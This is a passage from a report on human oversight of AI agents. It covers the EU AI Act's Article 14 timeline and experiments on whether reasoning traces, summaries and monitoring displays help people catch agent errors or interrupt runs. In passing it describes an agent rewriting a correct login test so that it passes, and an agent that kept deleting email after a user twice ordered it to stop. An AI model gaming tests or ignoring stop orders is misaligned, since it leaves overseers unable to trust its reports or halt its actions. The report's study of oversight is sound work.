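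Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and certain AI systems in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while an ordinary coding agent or an assistant that tidies someone's inbox probably would not. Most of the incidents and usage data that people cite about interrupting agents therefore concern systems outside Article 14.

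The article also does not apply yet, even to the systems it covers. The obligations for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a July amendment moved them to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI in regulated products, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a start date of August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight bodies as reasons for the delay.

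## Does reading the reasoning help people catch mistakes?

People who want full reasoning traces expect them to help readers catch more of the model's mistakes. Defenders of summaries expect a short account to provide most of that benefit. Supporters of approval at chosen points rely less on the reader, but an approval request usually includes some explanation of the proposed action, and that explanation could also mislead.

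Researchers have tested these expectations in several controlled experiments since late 2025. Seeing the model's reasoning often made people trust it more or agree with it more often. The effect on their accuracy varied a lot between experiments.

### Full trace, summary or answer alone

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) compared all three designs that providers argue about. They gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI chat window beside the questions. One group saw only the model's answers. Another saw the full trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The last group saw a short summary with the answer. Everyone had to send at least one prompt per problem and wait for the complete response before answering.

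The researchers chose problems on which the models were right exactly half the time. Someone who copied the model on every problem would therefore score 5 out of 10, and could beat that only by overruling it. The researchers had predicted in advance that both the trace and the summary would raise scores:

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
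| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who saw only the answers solved 1.18 more problems than they would have by copying the model, and people who saw the full trace solved 0.46 more. Each figure is the number of the model's mistakes that a person fixed minus the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones. The full-trace group therefore gained less than half as much from using its own judgment. The two groups guessed almost the same score for themselves, so the full-trace group overestimated itself by more.

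Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In the answer-only group, confidence averaged 6.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The gap was 4.7 points with the full trace and 6.2 with the summary, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. A supervisor who looks more closely only when they feel doubtful would get little help from any of the three displays.

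The full-trace result has two confounds. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's raw traces, so the full-trace group used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b while the other two groups used GPT-5. Both models scored 5 on the chosen problems, but one model's mistakes may have sounded more convincing than the other's. Also, only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues think this should have helped, because it gave people a chance to form their own view first. But it might also have hurt, since anyone who didn't press the button could miss a correct answer. Reading the trace may not have caused the drop from 6.18 to 5.46.

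Neither problem affects the comparison between the summary and the answer alone, which used the same model and no button, so it gives the study's firmest result. The summary made no detectable difference to scores, so there is no sign that it helped people catch mistakes, but it raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83. People also rated the version with the summary as more interesting and exciting to use, and these ratings predicted overestimation better than trust did.

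The participants' own descriptions help explain why. In the full-trace group, 35% mostly took the model's answers, 31% used the trace as a guide to the problem, and 10% found it a burden, including one person who called the responses "so incredibly long". Only 21% worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning, which is roughly what a supervisor needs to do. In the summary group, 29% did this. One participant solved the problem while waiting for the model to finish reasoning, then checked the model's logic.

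### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

People can improve a score out of ten by accepting more of the model's right answers or by rejecting more of its wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured these two abilities separately. High school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The researchers wanted problems that participants couldn't solve but knew enough to understand. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

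There were five groups of 25 people:

| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

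According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and only the arguments for and against help people tell the difference. The table only partly supports this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the raw trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones.

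Subtracting the second column from the first gives one measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The difference is 6 points with no explanation and 21 points with either the raw trace or the two-sided arguments. Readers of the trace were therefore about as good at telling right from wrong as readers of the two-sided arguments, but they were more inclined to say yes.

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the two-sided arguments, but the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference amounts to roughly seven judgments.

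Which display is best also depends on how often the model is right. If the model is right with probability $p$, and people accept right answers at rate $a_R$ and wrong ones at rate $a_W$, their share of correct judgments is

$$p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

When the model is right half the time ($p = 0.5$), as in the experiment, readers of the raw trace and readers of the two-sided arguments both judge about 60% of answers correctly. If the model were right 90% of the time and people kept accepting answers at the same rates, readers of the trace would judge 72% correctly and readers of both arguments 66%. If it were right only 20% of the time, readers of the trace would do worse, with 52% correct compared with 56%.

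An explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with a model that is usually right. This may be what happened in *LLM4Trust* (2026), where 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations. With the explanations, their accuracy was 29% higher and their confidence 25% higher. The same persuasiveness does harm when the explanation is false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues report in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

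Someone supervising an agent mostly cares about $a_W$, the share of wrong answers that people accept. That share was between 50% and 60% whether or not people had read the raw trace.

Palod and colleagues also asked whether the explanation helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. When readers of the raw trace said yes, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said no, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. When people found a trace or summary unhelpful, the answer was usually wrong, so confusion was a fairly useful warning. A provider that rewrites a confusing trace as a clear summary might remove that warning. The experiment didn't test this directly, though people found the summaries helpful slightly more often than the traces.

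### When the user knows something the model doesn't

In the login example, only the user may know that the test is correct. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied a simplified version of this situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They had 752 people act as hiring managers and decide on 40 candidates. For each candidate, a participant made a first decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision.

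For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also had a rating for personality fit. The researchers told participants that the AI lacked this rating, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right decision. Some people saw only the words "AI is thinking", some saw a single paragraph of reasoning, and some saw a longer version with three separate reasons:

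| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in every group used the extra rating, and it made them considerably more accurate. But those who saw the AI's reasoning deferred to it about four percentage points more often, even though they knew it was missing the most important fact. One paragraph of reasoning raised agreement about as much as the longer version.

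The accuracy gain is the difference between the two halves of the experiment. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when deferring to the AI made sense. That higher starting point would make the gain smaller even if people did just as well at the end. The agreement rates in the second half don't depend on first-half accuracy, and they still show more deference.

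The text in this experiment also differed a lot from a raw trace. To make the long version, the researchers had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning as three reasons for the final decision, phrased as though the writer were still working it out. Their instructions for the short version ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read a one-sided case for the answer, with most of the doubt removed. This seems to me a better test of persuasive summaries than of raw reasoning, though it is still relevant to products that show summaries.

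Fernandes and colleagues suggest that products should ask users for their own view while the model is working, before they see its reasoning. Deciding first may well reduce overreliance, but in the hiring experiment everyone had already committed to a decision, and persuasive reasoning still swayed them.

### Which flaws readers notice

A reader who pays attention will still find some errors harder to see than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people one everyday situation with an image, GPT-4's reasoning about it, and a moral verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact. In the rest they removed a step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied whether the verdict matched the view of most people. The table gives the share of readers who reported an error in the reasoning:

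| Planted flaw | Verdict matched the majority view | Verdict went against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people often overlook flawed reasoning when they agree with the outcome. But 27% of readers reported an error in undamaged reasoning when the verdict went against the majority view, presumably because they disliked the verdict. Subtracting the rate for undamaged reasoning from each column leaves 27 and 21 points for a missing step, 51 and 55 for a contradiction, and 47 and 51 for an invented detail. This crude correction suggests that readers noticed the planted flaws about equally often in both columns, and that disagreeing with a verdict mainly made them more likely to report an error whether or not there was one.

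The difference between types of flaw survives the correction. Readers noticed a missing step about half as often as a contradiction or an invented detail. A contradiction is there on the page, while a reader can find a missing step only by working out what should have been there. (Some participants may also have considered the missing step too obvious to mention.)

Summaries make this problem worse, since they consist of whatever is left after someone removes most of the steps.

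Confident wording also made readers less likely to report an error. When the researchers had GPT-4 add words such as "definitely" and "clearly" without changing the content, the share who reported one fell from 38.3% to 31.2% when the verdict matched the majority view, and from 62.3% to 52.0% when it didn't. Adding "might" and "perhaps" made little difference compared with neutral wording. Park and colleagues also examined the explanations of six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found words of certainty in 23% to 36% of outputs and hedges in only 4% to 9%.

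In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with 68 people and simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. They added a sentence expressing confidence or uncertainty to the end of the model's reasoning. People accepted 96% of the answers with the confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% with the uncertain one. The researchers assigned these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so the sentences were no guide to the answer's quality.

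A flaw in the reasoning lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%. In the published example, the answer is right even when the reasoning puts Miami in California, so accepting it was correct and not necessarily careless. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how people react to bad reasoning than of whether they catch bad answers.

Sun and colleagues also varied whether the reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the user clicked a button. They found no significant difference in trust, confidence or acceptance. This is mildly reassuring about products like the Claude app, which shows its summary only when the user clicks. But each version had only 22 or 23 participants, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In their comments, participants asked for steps they could check one at a time and for a summary they could expand into the full version.

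### When readers do find the errors

The clearest evidence for showing reasoning comes from experiments in which people had to look for mistakes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested 125 people on a standard written trace and three interactive versions of it. A language model built the interactive versions by putting the original reasoning into a small web page as text, program code or a graph.

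| Display | Errors detected | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard trace | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

Readers of the standard trace missed 26.5% of the errors, while readers of the graph missed 14.4% and were slightly faster. So the way a product lays out its reasoning can make a large difference to how many errors people catch, even when the reasoning is the same. The comparison doesn't include people who saw only the answer, so we can't tell from it how much the standard trace helped.

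Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 people. It would be easy to cite their study as evidence that reasoning doesn't help people evaluate answers, because the formats people liked best often served them badly. But ordinary step-by-step reasoning did very well. The researchers planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts and asked people to point to the step that contained it:

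| Format | Found the faulty step | Reported an error in sound reasoning | Favorite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Majority result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A reusable template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The sixth format was a direct answer, with almost no reasoning in which to locate an error, so it isn't much of a baseline.

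The 95.5% figure comes from very favorable conditions. The reasoning averaged fewer than four steps. Each person saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could learn the right solution from one version and use it to check another. The errors in plain steps all involved arithmetic or logic puzzles, whereas two of the other formats also had errors in factual questions. Each person judged each format only once, so each percentage rests on fewer than 50 judgments.

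The mismatch between what people liked and what helped them still matters. The format with a plan was the most popular, yet readers located only 57% of its errors. Similarly, Fernandes and colleagues found that people who said they planned and monitored their work with AI more carefully overestimated their scores slightly more. A company that chooses a display by asking users what they prefer could easily pick one that makes supervision worse.

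### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies used different tasks. Zhou and colleagues and Lim and colleagues had people look for errors. In the LSAT experiment, people had to solve a problem, and most of them used the reasoning as help. People told to find the wrong step will check the reasoning as they read, but users of ordinary products rarely get that instruction. The high detection rates therefore show how well people can find errors when they try, while the LSAT results are probably closer to what people do by default.

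The successful experiments also used short texts. Readers spent 64.7 seconds on a standard trace, enough time to read about 260 words at 240 words a minute. Lim and colleagues' participants had about four steps to examine. Both groups could plausibly read everything, unlike someone facing the 15,000-word trace in the earlier example. Even a reader who catches 95% of the errors in what they read would miss any in the part they don't reach.

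It is harder to show that length alone makes readers worse at catching mistakes. In the hiring experiment, one paragraph of reasoning had the same effect on agreement as three. Palod and colleagues compared raw traces with summaries of the same traces in under 250 words, and people judged correctly 60.4% of the time with the trace and 56.2% with the summary. That difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that long traces confuse people and summaries fix the problem. The main evidence that full traces do harm is the LSAT experiment, which used a trace from a different model.

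Then there is the question of whether a reader can check a given step. A wrong multiplication can be checked with the numbers on the page. Checking a claim about advanced physics requires knowledge that many readers lack, and for a moral judgment there may be nothing definite to check against. Palod and colleagues' results by familiarity are interesting here:

| What participants said about the problem | Answer only | Raw trace | Summary |
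|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

The figures are shares of correct judgments. People who couldn't solve the problem did better with the trace, while those who already knew the answer did best without any reasoning. Although the second group could check more of the steps, perhaps comparing the AI's answer with their own worked better, and the trace only distracted them. But the problems were meant to be too hard for the participants, so the top row presumably rests on few responses, and I wouldn't put much weight on it.

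Programmers can often check code by running it. None of these experiments gave people such an outside check. Fernandes and colleagues propose comparing problems that people can check immediately, for instance with a software test or a calculator, with problems they can't. The checkable problems would be much closer to what someone supervising a coding agent faces.

In the login example, a sentence like "the test looks outdated, so I'll rewrite it" is short, and the user can compare it with something they know. Readers who see it and are looking for trouble should be fairly good at catching the mistake. But they could miss it among thousands of other words, or drop their objection if the agent surrounds the plan with confident reasons, as people did to some extent in the hiring experiment.

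### Nobody could interrupt

These experiments all tested how people judge an answer or completed reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues allowed unlimited follow-up questions, but only after each response had finished. In the hiring experiment, the reasoning appeared word by word at 20 words a second, five times the reading speed of 240 words a minute, and participants had to wait for the AI's conclusion before making their final decision. The other experiments gave people reasoning a model had produced in advance. None of the experiments measured whether readers spot a problem early enough to stop a run, or how often they would stop a run that was going well.

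Reading during a run might be easier in one respect, because the reader can't yet be swayed by a final answer. The full-trace group in the LSAT experiment saw no answer until the trace ended, and it had the lowest scores, though the change of model makes that hard to interpret. But a live reader has less time and can't use the final answer to decide which parts of the reasoning to focus on.

Chen and colleagues suggest letting users interrupt the AI's reasoning to ask, "Did you consider this factor I know?" They point out that users would first have to realize they know something the AI doesn't. In the hiring experiment, the researchers had told participants that they had such information.

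## Do people notice trouble while an agent is working?

To stop an agent in time, a person has to be watching at the right moment and recognize that something is wrong. The experiments on reasoning text tested only whether people recognize that something is wrong. Someone supervising an agent usually has other things to do and often doesn't know how long the run will take.

Interviews and laboratory studies suggest that supervision tends to fail like this:

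1. The agent works for several minutes, or for a time nobody can predict.
2. The person turns to something else.
3. When they come back, they have to work out what the agent has done, which takes effort.
4. To save that effort, they check that the result looks finished and plausible, and accept it.

The evidence for each step comes mostly from different studies, and it is much stronger for the last step than for the others.

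### Too long to watch

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company to describe their most recent waits. One said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and 11 said they switched to other work, so most evidently did both at different times. Seven mentioned phones or social media, on which they tended to spend longer than they had intended.

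Watching an agent work sometimes helped, as when one participant saw that it was looking in the wrong folder and stopped the run. But people mostly found the reasoning traces illegible, and one participant missed the end of runs "all the time" despite watching for it.

Developers seem to watch less. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never sought out the agent's reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took abnormally long. The researchers suspect the developers monitored so little because they had split their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so a glance was enough. Two developers also found it inefficient and unreliable to correct an agent mid-run, which gives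 people less reason to watch for mistakes.

The two groups used different tools for different work, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Both results rely on people's memories of their own habits, as do the interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), where one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

In the first of three Microsoft studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else, and review its work later, largely because it was slow. But the researchers had participants run three tasks at once to encourage multitasking, so the study can't show how they would have divided their attention otherwise.

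None of these studies varied the length of an agent's run to see when people leave or what they miss as a result. Longer waits very plausibly draw attention away, but the evidence is mostly people's own accounts.

### What waiting does to judgment

A long wait might also affect people who stay, for instance if they take it as a sign that the model is thinking carefully. Researchers have tested this directly, but only with much shorter waits.

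In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chat assistant for writing and advice tasks. The first word of each reply took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to appear. The software delayed GPT-4o's replies artificially, so a longer wait didn't mean a better answer. People still rated the replies as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). Neither their trust in the information nor the number of prompts they sent differed reliably.

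Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical problem. Only five described using the time productively, for example to plan their next question.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied waiting in ordinary use, mainly with data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Congestion slowed some answers regardless of their content. Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers gained no detectable advantage in the votes. But each doubling of the wait in the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of a little over 20%. ChatGPT users also became less likely to continue when congestion slowed a reply.

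People ask follow-up questions for many reasons besides checking an answer, so fewer follow-up questions after a wait are only weak evidence that waiting reduces checking.

The way an answer appeared had a much larger effect. The website sometimes replayed a stored answer all at once instead of streaming a new one. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways, and found that the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version incorrect more often, so people's judgment of an answer's accuracy can evidently depend on how it appears, even when the text is the same.

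Little here suggests that waiting several minutes would make people trust an agent more. The greater harm from such waits is probably that people leave.

### Watching and still missing it

The first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was live, and participants could use Magentic-UI's controls to deal with the problems they saw. (These were apparently the same sessions that Mozannar and colleagues drew on.) The person and the agent together still got many results wrong:

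| Task | Wrong results | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart had gained only two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Compare annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's price it couldn't find |

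These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

The agent estimated the child's price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three people noticed, but none got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this. The software had prompted one of them, and the other "happened to be watching the task at the right time". Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

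In total, 16 of 31 attempts failed. The study had no comparison group working without an agent, and spotting a problem didn't guarantee that the agent could fix it, so inattention doesn't explain all the failures. But the aquarium task shows that people can miss an assumption even when they have every control they need.

People notice some problems only when they see the agent act. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't specify a brand until they saw the agent going against their preference. They may not have known beforehand that the brand mattered to them. Someone who wasn't watching the screen would have found out later, perhaps after the purchase.

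Someone supervising an agent that operates a browser has to follow both the web page and the agent's messages. Seven participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) had trouble processing both in real time. One had not turned on the preview of the agent's actions on the page, and did not notice the agent adding four croissants to the cart.

Watching an agent can also narrow what a person looks at. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each containing one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They watched Operator in a recording rather than live, and could pause the recording, or skip it if they disagreed with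 what Operator was doing.

Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their own table shows ten improvements, four ties at 100%, and two declines. The agent probably deserves much of the credit as well. When Operator worked without a supervisor in an earlier phase, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. People supervising it avoided those 11 at least 90% of the time. They did much worse on the five where Operator had left the decision to the user:

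| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

Averaged over these five tasks, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time, compared with 33% when they worked alone, though only about 11 people did each task in each condition. The result suggests that asking for confirmation often isn't enough, because the person may approve without noticing the problem.

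Supervisors often succeeded by abandoning the task at the first odd behavior, such as Operator not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This didn't require spotting the manipulation. Participants said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

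Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent made its choices. Showing its reasoning might have helped them, but the extra text would have given more to keep up with to the eight participants who were already switching between the agent's written plan and its actions. Those eight often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

### Coming back to a run

People who leave and return can have trouble catching up. One participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said that after missing the relevant point in the agent's work, "it's hard for me to go back." Nine of the 12 participants complained that the agent's text, screenshots and plans were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to meaningful steps.

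*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from a survey of 15 users of generative AI and sessions with three experts. After a long wait, people often had to scroll through logs or chat histories to work out what had happened. Some switched back periodically during the run to avoid this. One person who switched back constantly said, "I don't want to lose my flow." Another checked the agent's to-do list at the start and then returned to other work, which is close to stepping in at chosen points.

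Programmers also have to understand code they didn't write. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it took quite a while to find out how to make a very small change, such as adjusting a font size. If a developer asks the agent to fix a mistake, they may have to review everything again, because the agent could have changed other parts of the program.

Pu and colleagues point out that people who leave an ordinary task usually lose the time it takes to resume, but an agent may finish, get stuck or need an answer while they are away. They therefore have to keep track of both the agent and whatever else they are doing. Some participants opened a second chat to ask questions during the wait, found that it had none of the first chat's context, and started another agent run just to gather that context again.

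People clearly dislike coming back to a long run. None of these interviews measured how much understanding they lose by leaving, or how long they take to regain it. Someone who had watched throughout might also struggle to explain what the agent did.

### Activity without evidence

The best evidence on how people check an agent's work comes from a controlled experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. They gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect in two others. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

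The sessions were live, but people judged code the agent had already delivered, so the study tests whether they recognized trouble, not whether they would interrupt the agent in time.

People easily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The fix rate rose from 27.8% in the first round of three tasks to 51.4% in the second. It also varied by task, from 8% to 75%.

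On the tasks with silent defects, average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 out of 5 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. In the first round, people who fixed the defect averaged 4.30 and people who missed it averaged 4.12. Of the 43 misses, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5, so asking these users whether they were sure would have revealed almost nothing about whether they had missed the defect.

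Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.

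The largest loss comes between the first two stages. People were active in 65 tasks, but in 23 of these they only did something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its code. One task shows why this often fails. The program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a canceled charge would necessarily reveal this. But after a $50 charge and a $50 refund, the faulty program would give a total of $50 instead of zero. To think of that test, a person has to consider what could be wrong with this particular program.

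Even good evidence sometimes went to waste. In five tasks, people produced a result that exposed the defect and didn't realize what it meant.

In the second round, participants aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. They did extra checking in about 92% of these tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, so checking more often doesn't explain the improvement. Between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had performed, which may have taught them what to look for, though practice could also explain part of the gain.

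Time spent and typing are hard to interpret as signs of good supervision. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but those who caught it also had to spend time fixing it. They also spent more of the time not typing when they caught the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Visible activity, including frequent interruptions, may therefore not be proof of close attention.

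Knowing how to program seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that people become good supervisors simply by using agents a lot.

### Good enough to accept

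The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described relying on several shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's finished work:

- They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it. One said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the explanations or a summary of the changes for anything odd.
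- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject, for instance when it used an unfamiliar programming library.

These shortcuts make sense when a task is small and a mistake would do little harm. Reading every line could take longer than writing the code. But in the login example, the wrongly rewritten test passes, so a developer who returns after a few minutes and checks the test results will see nothing wrong.

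A process that looks sensible can mislead people in the same way. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people review completed Magentic-UI runs in three formats. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

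The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants again reviewed finished work. They saw four runs with the original display and four with a new one that also showed requirements and assumptions and linked them to the evidence. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
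| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose by two judgments out of 48, and the published averages imply that people did not catch more errors with the new display. They identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two right answers with the original and none with the new one.

With only 12 participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only narrowly statistically significant. Still, if the display makes people more confident while they miss just as many errors, saving 40 seconds doesn't make up for it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement contributed to the problem, because they appeared whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

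These conditions were also more favorable than everyday use. Participants knew they were supposed to judge each answer, had about five minutes to do it, and could use a browser to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't normally go to that much trouble.

### Getting people to look in time

If people won't watch continuously, the software could tell them when to look. Visible failures got people's attention in the programming experiment, but the effect may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It would fit what one of their interviewees described doing, which was to examine an AI system's work at first and stop thinking about it once it seemed to be doing a good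 job.

Chang and colleagues tested a warning system while an agent was running. Their prototype, Sidekick, keeps a small window on the screen with a one-sentence status, a screenshot and a color. A second model compares the screen before and after each action to check whether the action had its intended effect. The window turns yellow after more than three consecutive errors and orange after more than six. After more than eight, it turns red and the software pauses the agent. When the user returns to the agent, they get a summary of what it did while they were away, and the agent waits until the summary ends.

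In the experiment, 30 people answered arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. They did better with Sidekick than when they worked alone or received written updates in a chat or a small window. The improvement was in the spreadsheet task, and their arithmetic didn't suffer. This is the most direct evidence here that people can look away from a running agent and still step in on time. The automatic pause may explain part of the benefit, since it works even if nobody notices the colors.

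Sidekick is best suited to an agent that is visibly stuck or doing something other than what it intended. In the login example, the agent intends to rewrite the test and does so competently. If the second model judged each action against that intention, the window would stay green.

Sidecar, a prototype by Pu and colleagues, may be better suited to that problem. It puts a second chat beside the agent and lists decisions the agent has made without asking. If the list showed that the agent had treated the test as outdated, the developer would have a specific decision to object to. In a trial with 16 people, Sidecar reduced the time participants spent away from the task and helped them notice gaps in their instructions. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to what the agent was doing. The main gains were in focus and involvement,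 which may or may not lead people to stop more runs that are going wrong.

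## What happens when a user interrupts

A user who notices a mistake still has to get the system to respond. Summer Yue twice typed an order for an AI agent to stop, but it kept deleting email.

### From "Update" to mid-turn steering

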